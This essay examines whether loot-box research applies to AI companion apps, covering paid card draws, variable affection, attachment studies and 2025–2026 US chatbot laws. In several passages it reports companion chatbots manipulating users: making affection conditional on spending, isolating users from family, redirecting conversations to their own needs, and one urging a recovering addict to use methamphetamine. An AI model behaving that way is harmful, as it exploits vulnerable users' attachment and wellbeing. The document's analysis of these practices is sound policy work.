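Zendle, Cairns and Barnett (2020), in *Paying for loot boxes is linked to problem gambling*, tested whether features that make some loot boxes more like gambling strengthen the link between spending and gambling problems. They surveyed 1,200 adults who had opened a loot box in the past month and ranked them by how much they had spent. In games where players could sell their prizes on an in-game marketplace, each step up the ranking went with 0.139 more points on the 27-point gambling questionnaire, compared with 0.052 in other games. This difference explained only about 1% more of the variation in gambling problems. Near misses and in-game currencies explained about half as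 much. Even in games without these features, players who spent more tended to have more gambling problems.

This supports the case against paid draws in companion apps, because the loot-box findings are relevant to Talkie's cards whether or not they have a resale market or a spinning reel. It doesn't support the case against unpredictable affection, since all the spending studied was for prizes.

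### Three kinds of unpredictability

Companion apps have several sorts of unpredictable reward, and they resemble loot boxes to very different degrees.

| | Paid card draws | Free gifts and irregular messages | Variation in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money staked | On every draw | None | None, unless the app charges for messages |
| Possible loss | Money | Time and attention | Time, sleep, contact with friends |
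| Speed of repetition | Seconds | The app decides | Seconds |
| Rarity of the top prize | Odds not publicly documented | Unknown | No fixed prize |
| Pity timer | None documented | None documented | None, but users can ask for warmth |
| Resemblance to gambling | Close | Slight | Slight |
| Attachment to the giver | Possible | Strong for some users | Strong for some users |

The loot-box evidence transfers well to paid draws and poorly to the other two cases. In the 2020 survey by Zendle and colleagues, people who opened only free boxes averaged 2.19 on the gambling questionnaire, and people who paid averaged 5.41. Both groups got random rewards, so randomness alone can't explain the gap. Gamblers may be more willing to pay. The survey also left out players who never open loot boxes, so free boxes could still be linked to gambling. But a teenager who gets free gifts from a chatbot is more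 like the people who opened only free boxes.

A child who buys random card draws can overspend in a companion app as well as in a game. Scimex's *Some players are spending more on loot boxes than they can afford* reports researchers' concern that loot boxes could cause adolescents financial harm, and card draws sold by a companion app raise the same concern. A child who uses a free chatbot can lose time but can't go into debt by using it. Even if he chatted until three every morning, he would score zero on the gambling questionnaires if he never placed a bet.

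The finding on **speed of repetition** applies to draws and, more loosely, to conversation. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, who spent 15 years studying video slot machines, says in KQED's *What Slot Machines and Apps Have in Common* that the gambling industry's own research found that people who play faster also gamble for longer. The finding has little bearing on unprompted messages, because users can't hurry them.

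Schüll also lists playing alone and having no natural stopping point. A chatbot conversation resembles a slot machine in both respects at least as closely as a loot box does, because a player eventually runs out of currency, while a chatbot can always reply again. But none of these features requires randomness, so if they are what keeps a teenager writing, a predictable chatbot could have the same effect.

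**Rarity of the top prize.** Surveys of loot-box players usually record how much they spend but not the odds of the prizes they were trying to win. They therefore provide little evidence about rarity that could carry over to companion apps, even to the apps' paid draws. Conversations have no list of prizes, so the user decides which messages are special. Most companions are also warm so often that warmth is hardly rare.

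A pity timer guarantees a player a rare item after a set number of failed attempts, such as 90. Almost no findings about pity timers carry over to companion apps, because hardly anyone has studied how they affect players. A chatbot user can end a disappointing run by asking for a kinder reply, which is more like buying the item directly than waiting for the guarantee.

**Resemblance to gambling.** Teenagers' attitudes to gambling and their intention to try it accounted for part of the effect found in Belgium. Linky's slot machines could plausibly influence teenagers the same way, even those who never pay, because a fifteen-year-old who enjoys them may come to think of gambling as ordinary fun. Affectionate messages teach her nothing about betting, so there is no reason to expect conversations to influence her this way.

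Loot-box research doesn't address attachment to the giver of the reward, since players don't usually feel attached to the shop. Companion apps use the user's relationship with the companion to sell things. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika shows the companion in the background of its subscription screens, and that the companion responds happily when the user buys something for it. If this puts extra pressure on users, loot-box findings would underestimate the harm from paid draws in such an app.

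### A different kind of harm

Critics of companion apps worry mainly about dependence, but loot-box studies mostly measure gambling, and the choice of outcome matters a great deal. Etchells and colleagues also asked about disordered gaming, whose symptoms include being unable to cut down on play. They measured the link with each outcome using Kendall's tau, a correlation based on rankings.

| Spending on | Link with problem gambling | Link with disordered gaming |
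|---|---|---|
| Loot boxes | 0.201 | 0.105 |
| Other purchases in games | 0.074 | 0.173 |

Random purchases are more strongly linked to gambling, while purchases with known contents are more strongly linked to disordered gaming. Disordered gaming is much closer than gambling to losing control over chatbot use, so this result probably weakens the comparison more than the card packs do. It comes from a single survey of adults, and people who play constantly may buy more of everything. Still, it doesn't support the idea that randomness makes a product hard to stop using.

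Palmer and colleagues similarly distinguish the harms of excessive loot-box buying, which they describe as mainly financial and closer to gambling disorder, from the social withdrawal and poor sleep typical of excessive gaming. Accounts of dependence on companions sound more like the harms of excessive gaming. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, one user describes having a panic attack after waking to find the chatbot's site unavailable. The paper defines dependence by what became less important to the user than the companion, as well as by how often they used it.

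The users may also differ. Nearly three-quarters of the adults in the survey by Etchells and colleagues were male, as were nearly nine in ten of the older teenagers in Zendle, Meyer and Over's survey. Among Austrian teenagers, girls used Snapchat's chatbot more than boys did. A finding about young men on gaming forums may not hold for a lonely thirteen-year-old girl, even if both buy the same card.

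### Does intermittent affection create stronger bonds?

Loot-box research may also miss one way companion apps are worse, which is that unpredictable affection may bind people more tightly than steady affection. This idea comes mostly from research on abusive relationships. *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* (Dutton and Painter, 1993) tested traumatic bonding theory, which holds that intermittent abuse creates strong emotional attachment, by interviewing 75 women who had recently left abusive partners.

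Six months later, the women's attachment to their former partners had fallen by only about 27%. The best predictors of attachment after the separation were features of the relationship, especially how intermittent the abuse had been and how the balance of power had changed. *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* reports that the total amount of abuse, its intermittency and differences in power together accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment at six months, though intermittency alone may account for much less.

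Some companions behave in ways that resemble these relationships. Chen and Hiniker report that companions made their love conditional on how much the user invested, and that some told users their family or friends would never understand them. In the University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build ‘trauma bonds’ with victims*, a woman describes spending hours wondering what she had done to make her loving partner suddenly "switch". The boy who rereads his messages to find out why tonight's replies are flat may be experiencing a mild version of this.

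The evidence on trauma bonding is a poor guide to what would happen to him, though. *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* notes that there is no widely accepted theory of why victims become attached to abusers, and that Dutton and Painter's theory also requires a marked imbalance of power. A chatbot can't hit its user or control their money. Relief at the end of a frightening period may also be a powerful reward in itself, and a chatbot doesn't provide that kind of relief by becoming more talkative.

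The study also had no comparison group of women who had left reliably kind partners, and people grieve for those partners too. All the women had left their partners, so the most strongly attached may have been missing from the sample. Dutton and Painter's *The Battered Woman Syndrome* (1993) covers 50 battered and 25 emotionally abused women, apparently the same 75 as in this study, so it isn't an independent replication.

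There is better reason to think that attachment adds a pressure that loot boxes lack and that doesn't depend on unpredictability. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, companions often expressed needs of their own, which made users feel responsible for them. Users who went to a chatbot for comfort could end up comforting it instead. When one man complained that he was tired of studying, his companion turned the conversation to its own needs.

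### Likes on social media

Likes are a less extreme kind of social reward, and researchers have measured their effects on a much larger scale. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by about 4,000 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. People posted again sooner when their posts had recently been getting more likes. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when the rate of likes was high for that person than when it was low.

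To check that likes were the cause, the researchers ran an experiment that let 176 people post memes for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes during one half of the session and 10 to 19 during the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

This is good evidence that approval works as a reward, but it doesn't show that unpredictable approval works better. In both halves, the number of likes was equally likely to take any of ten values, so it was equally hard to predict (a standard deviation of 2.9). Only the average changed, from 4.5 to 14.5. If a chatbot's warmth works like these likes, a companion that is warm every time should get more messages than one that is warm half the time, which is the opposite of what the slot-machine comparison suggests.

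Tripling the number of likes changed people's timing by about a tenth. Lindström and colleagues cite evidence that adolescents are more sensitive to social rewards than adults, so adolescents may respond more strongly, but the experiment didn't test this.

### The missing experiment

A trial that gave people the same amount of affection on two different schedules could settle much of the argument without involving children.

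Suppose researchers recruit adults to use a companion app for twelve weeks. Everyone gets the same twenty gifts, such as outfits and pictures, during their first sixty visits. Half the participants get a gift on every third visit, and a counter shows when the next one is due. For the others, a computer assigns the gifts to visits at random. A visit counts only if an hour has passed since the last one, so nobody can collect everything in an evening.

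The researchers also have the companion give the gifts with an affectionate message to half of each group, while the other half receives them through a menu. This would separate the effect of unpredictability from that of attachment to the giver. A second version could replace the gifts with praise, using the same twenty prewritten messages for everyone so that only the timing differs.

The trial would have three main outcomes:

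- **Return visits.** After the sixtieth visit the gifts stop, and the researchers count how often people come back. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults who use chatbots, suggests that how often people return, and how this changes over time, may indicate dependence better than the length of each session.
- **Failed attempts to stop.** Halfway through, while gifts are still coming, everyone who is willing tries to stay off the app for a week. Their payment doesn't depend on whether they manage it. Agarwal and colleagues use a similar definition of relapse, in which someone tries to quit, fails and goes back.
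- **Wellbeing.** Participants report their loneliness, sleep and time with friends at the start, at the end and three months later. They should also say in their own words whether they feel dependent, because existing dependence scales didn't match young adults' own judgements well in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*.

The competing hypotheses predict different results.

| Hypothesis | Return visits and failed attempts to stop | Wellbeing |
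|---|---|---|
| Random rewards are harmful in themselves | More with random gifts, whoever gives them | Worse with random gifts |
| Random rewards make people persist, without harm | More return visits with random gifts, but no more failed attempts | No difference |
| Attachment matters and randomness doesn't | More when the companion gives the gifts, on either schedule | No difference between schedules |
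| Attachment makes random rewards more powerful | Most with random gifts from the companion | Worst in that group, if the extra use is harmful |
| Reliable affection holds people best | Most with predictable gifts from the companion | Could go either way |

Only the first and fourth of these results would give critics of unpredictable affection the evidence of harm they need. The second would confirm Skinner's findings on persistence without showing that anyone was worse off.

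The trial would have to be large, but not impossibly so. Suppose 20% of people with predictable gifts fail to stay away for the week, compared with 28% of people with random gifts. The researchers would need about 880 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would need roughly 3,500 to detect whether the effect of randomness is 8 points larger when gifts come from a companion than when they come from a menu. With that many, they could also detect a wellbeing difference of about 0.1 standard deviations between the two schedules. Kirk and colleagues recruited more than half that number, and the French loneliness trial recruited over three times that number.

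Gifts should be free to participants, and the researchers should exclude people with gambling problems or a recent mental health crisis. They can tell everyone beforehand that the timing of gifts differs between groups. Adults are an imperfect substitute for teenagers, who may be more sensitive to a companion's approval. Clear harm in adults would be a strong warning about younger users, but finding no harm would be weaker reassurance.

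Companies may already have some of the relevant data. Chai has compared versions of its chatbot on live users, and other companies have probably tested different daily rewards or notifications. Researchers could use the records of adult accounts to count return visits and find people who deleted and then reinstalled the app, which is a reasonable sign of a failed attempt to stop. Etchells and colleagues call for this kind of access to game companies' data so that researchers don't have to rely on players' memories. The records wouldn't show how users felt, so the companies would have to add a short survey.

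Even a test on minors could be acceptable if it only removed random draws, because no child would see more of them than before. A company that had decided to replace its random draws with fixed prices could make the change for a randomly chosen half of its accounts a month before the rest. Researchers could then check whether the children who lost the draws first spent less, came back to the app less often or slept better during that month than the others.

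## How lawmakers have used the comparison

In 2025 California came close to restricting unpredictable rewards from companion chatbots, for adults as well as children. State Senator Steve Padilla's bill, SB 243, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". These correspond to Skinner's variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, called this pattern a "variable reinforcement schedule". Legislators dropped the clause in September, about a month before the bill became law.

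### The clause that California dropped

The clause was in the bill by 28 March 2025, the date of the version that California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) examined. It also covered the much broader practice of "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". A chatbot that ended every reply with a question might have broken that part without giving any unpredictable reward.

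The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) also uses a broad reading of the first part. It counts emotional cues as "rewards", for example an unsolicited message such as "I miss you", though such a message is more emotional pressure than a reward.

None of the three committee analyses cites a study of reward schedules or loot boxes. Their evidence is mostly news reports of suicide and self-harm, along with signs that chatbots flatter people. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted an essay's warning about an "echo chamber of affection", in which companions give users whatever they want. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a test in which a chatbot urged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. Both concern chatbots that agree too readily, which is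 nearly the opposite of rewarding users unpredictably.

The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics came closest to defending the clause itself. It wrote that "variable reward" mechanisms had long increased engagement with other digital products, often harming mental health. The passage the committees quoted doesn't mention any research.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that the clause restricted speech. It doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify limiting what all users, especially adults, could experience. A business coalition led by TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, but the objections the committees recorded were to the bill's definitions, its audits and the lawsuits it allowed.

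The amendments of 4 September removed the clause. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) says that the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill, but doesn't explain why the clause was removed. It still quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to the deleted words. The advocacy group Tech Oversight withdrew its support because of the amendments. Its letter, printed in California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), makes four complaints, including the loss of independent audits and a new exemption for video games. None of the four is about the reward clause, so even some of the bill's strongest supporters don't seem to have considered it essential.

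The law the governor signed in October 2025 deals mainly with disclosure and suicide. Companies must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell people they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. For users they know to be minors, companies must also issue reminders at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. None of these requirements prevents a chatbot from giving minors random gifts.

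### Rewards in the 2026 laws

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. Ten of these laws give minors extra protection, which generally includes limits on features that drive engagement, such as points or rewards.

The table compares four of them, all from 2026: Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546*, Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 525*, Hawaii's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* and Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225*.

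| | Nebraska and Hawaii | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law restricts | Points or similar rewards | A system of rewards or affirmations | Excessive praise, and purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship |
| Must the reward be unpredictable? | Yes | No | No |
| Purpose | To encourage more engagement | To reinforce behaviour or maximise time spent | For praise, to foster attachment or prolong use |
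| When it applies | The company knows, or is reasonably certain, that the user is under 18 | The company knows, or has reason to believe, that the user is a minor | The company knows that the user is under 18, or aims the chatbot at minors |
| In force | Hawaii since July 2026, Nebraska from July 2027 | 2027 | January 2027 |

Nebraska and Hawaii kept the idea behind California's deleted clause but limited it to minors and added a test of intent. Oregon's law applies to rewards "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", so it doesn't matter whether they are predictable. Suppose an app for teenagers tries to bring users back by giving them ten coins each day they open it. Nebraska's clause doesn't cover this reward because it is predictable, but Oregon's may. A random prize could break the rule in both states.

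Washington's legislature left unpredictability out of its law on companion chatbots, although slides from WaTech (2025), the state's technology agency, had listed "unpredictable rewards" among the chatbots' addictive features. The law's findings instead distinguish chatbots from video games and social media by their ability to imitate empathy, affection or intimacy. The law therefore bars a companion from prompting a child to return for emotional support or responding to a goodbye with simulated loneliness. Replika shows the companion's happiness at a gift, which might also be a problem in an app for minors if the companion made the gift seem necessary to the relationship.

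Hawaii's findings mention "gamification", but their main precedent is social media. They cite a March 2026 verdict in which a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about misleading consumers and endangering children. None of the four laws mentions loot boxes.

The rules on age may matter as much as those on rewards. A child who gives a false birth date can easily keep a company from being "reasonably certain" that she is a minor, which is Nebraska's standard. Oregon's standard, "reason to believe", is lower, so the company might have to start treating her as a child if she later writes about her eighth-grade homework. Companies that ignored such hints, as Character.AI and My AI did in the DIGILAW tests, would take a bigger legal risk in Oregon than in Nebraska.

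Oregon also lets injured users sue. In Nebraska only the attorney general can, and civil penalties can't exceed $500,000 per operator.

### California and New York return to the subject

California passed a second chatbot law, SB 1119, in September 2026. According to TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026), it requires risk assessments and independent audits. For children, usage limits and restricted chatbot memory are on by default, notifications are off, and only parents can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures against emotional manipulation that encourages children to withdraw from friends and family.

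Turning off notifications deals with the "I miss you" message much more simply than the deleted clause would have, because nobody has to decide whether the message is a reward or whether its timing is unpredictable. A related law signed the same day, AB 1709, bars social media companies from offering under-16s autoplay and feeds based on their history. Padilla defended the package by saying that the state couldn't repeat the mistakes it had made with social media.

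New York went further in October with S9051B, a law that Brinsa (2026) describes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. The law restricts twelve kinds of feature for users under 18, including flattery, simulated emotions, personal opinions and unsolicited emotional questions. It also treats all users as children until the company establishes that they are adults.

Under these rules, a chatbot that is always kind could cause a company more trouble than one that is occasionally kind. This is nearly the reverse of the slot-machine argument, though it fits the evidence that people become attached to steady warmth. The rules may also prohibit some harmless kindness. Brinsa cites the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which could be either encouragement or illegal flattery.

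Because chatbot replies vary randomly, even a rare bad reply might put a company in violation of the New York law, which covers certain behaviour "at any point" in a conversation. If one reply in 10,000 is flattering by accident, and 100,000 teenagers each get 50 replies a day, the company would have about 500 possible violations daily. California's "reasonable measures" standard is more lenient, because a company can point to what it did to prevent such replies.

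### Do loot-box rules already cover companion apps?

In January 2025, HoYoverse agreed to settle the Genshin Impact case by paying $20 million and no longer selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent. It must also disclose the odds and let players buy loot boxes directly with real money, as well as through the game's currencies. The order binds only HoYoverse, but the government relied partly on general consumer-protection law, which isn't limited to games. The government could bring a similar case against a companion app that misled children about the odds or cost of a card.

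The order and the chatbot laws treat older teenagers differently. The order allows HoYoverse to sell random heroes to sixteen-year-olds without parental consent. Hawaii's law bars companies from giving users of that age points at unpredictable intervals to keep them chatting, even if their parents consent.

The attorneys general of New York and Washington also sued over loot boxes in 2026. New York's suit is against Valve, the publisher of Counter-Strike, whose players can sell what they win. Resale matters because gambling laws generally require a stake, an element of chance and a prize of value. A Talkie card that users could sell for money would come much closer to meeting those requirements than one that stays in a user's collection.

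In *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (2018), a federal appeals court held that virtual chips in a casino app were a "thing of value" under Washington law, even without cash value, because they let customers keep playing. Linky's slot machines could raise the same issue if they take purchased currency and award extra plays.

Belgium's restriction on paid loot boxes rests on its general gambling law, so it could plausibly cover random draws in a companion app. PEGI, the European rating body for games, gives new games with paid random items a default rating of 16 from June 2026, but a companion app may not count as a game. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on loot boxes in games that minors can use. In the same resolution, it raised companion chatbots as a separate concern.

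### Writing a rule for draws and a rule for replies

The wording of the bans on unpredictable rewards in Nebraska and Hawaii leaves some doubt about whether they cover card draws. A girl who pays for a draw always gets a card immediately, so the timing of the reward is predictable and only the card's rarity varies. A company could also argue that a card she bought isn't a reward "similar" to points, or that it sells draws to make money and doesn't intend to increase engagement.

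A court might reject all these arguments, since a random prize is so clearly the sort of thing the legislators had in mind. California's deleted wording would have made the arguments harder to make, because a rare card arrives "after an inconsistent number of actions" with or without a pity timer. Nebraska and Hawaii kept the part of the phrase about intervals but omitted the part about actions, which fits loot boxes best.

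A simpler rule would ban companies from selling or giving minors any digital item whose contents depend on chance. It would cover both paid draws and the free gachas that Talkie's characters send, and nobody would have to prove what the company intended or what reinforcement schedule it used. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) proposes that requirements should be testable and based on concrete product features. This rule would meet that standard, because an inspector could check for random draws by opening the shop.

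Conversation is much harder to regulate this way. If a warm reply is a reward, almost every chatbot gives rewards after an inconsistent number of messages, because its software picks words partly at random. A company could remove that randomness by always using the most probable word. But the boy's message tonight follows a different conversation from last night's, so the reply could still be warmer or cooler in ways he can't predict. To comply fully, the company would have to make every reply equally warm, which would reward him every time, or equally flat, which would make the chatbot useless as a companion.

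The phrase "points or similar rewards" mostly avoids this problem, since a kind sentence isn't much like a point. Oregon's term "affirmations" does cover conversation, but only when the affirmations belong to a system whose purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximise time. Ordinary variation in replies has no such purpose. Chai's 2023 system chose replies because they were likely to keep users writing, so a company that used it with minors today would face much more legal risk. The same would be true of a chatbot that had learned to ration affection through engagement training, even if nobody at the company had planned it, because the training goal would be evidence of purpose.

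A purpose test is hard for outsiders to check. Two chatbots could send the same tender message, one because a company had trained it to keep children online and the other by chance. To tell them apart, a regulator would need the company's training records and the results of its tests on users.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The case for precaution is strongest for random draws. A follow-up study of teenagers could take years, and children would be buying cards in the meantime. If the draws turned out to be harmless, those children would have lost little from a ban, because the app could have sold them the same cards at fixed prices. The ban would probably have cost the companies little too, since in-app top-ups bring in only a small share of Talkie and Xingye's revenue.

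Critics have a stronger case when a rule restricts the conversation itself. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, warns that New York's law could restrict tutoring tools and homework help. The law also limits the use of personal information that a child disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. In another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier disclosure to warn her.

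The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to SB 243 was mainly about adults, so limiting the rules to minors answers part of it but doesn't remove the constitutional problem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that a law is based on content if officials have to examine a message to decide whether someone broke the law. Such laws are presumptively unconstitutional and survive only if they serve a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means. Officials can find a random card draw without reading anyone's messages, but they have to read them to decide whether praise was excessive.

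A state defending a ban on unpredictable affection from AI companions would have to persuade a court that the unpredictability harms children, but no experiment has yet tested whether it causes harm, even in adults.
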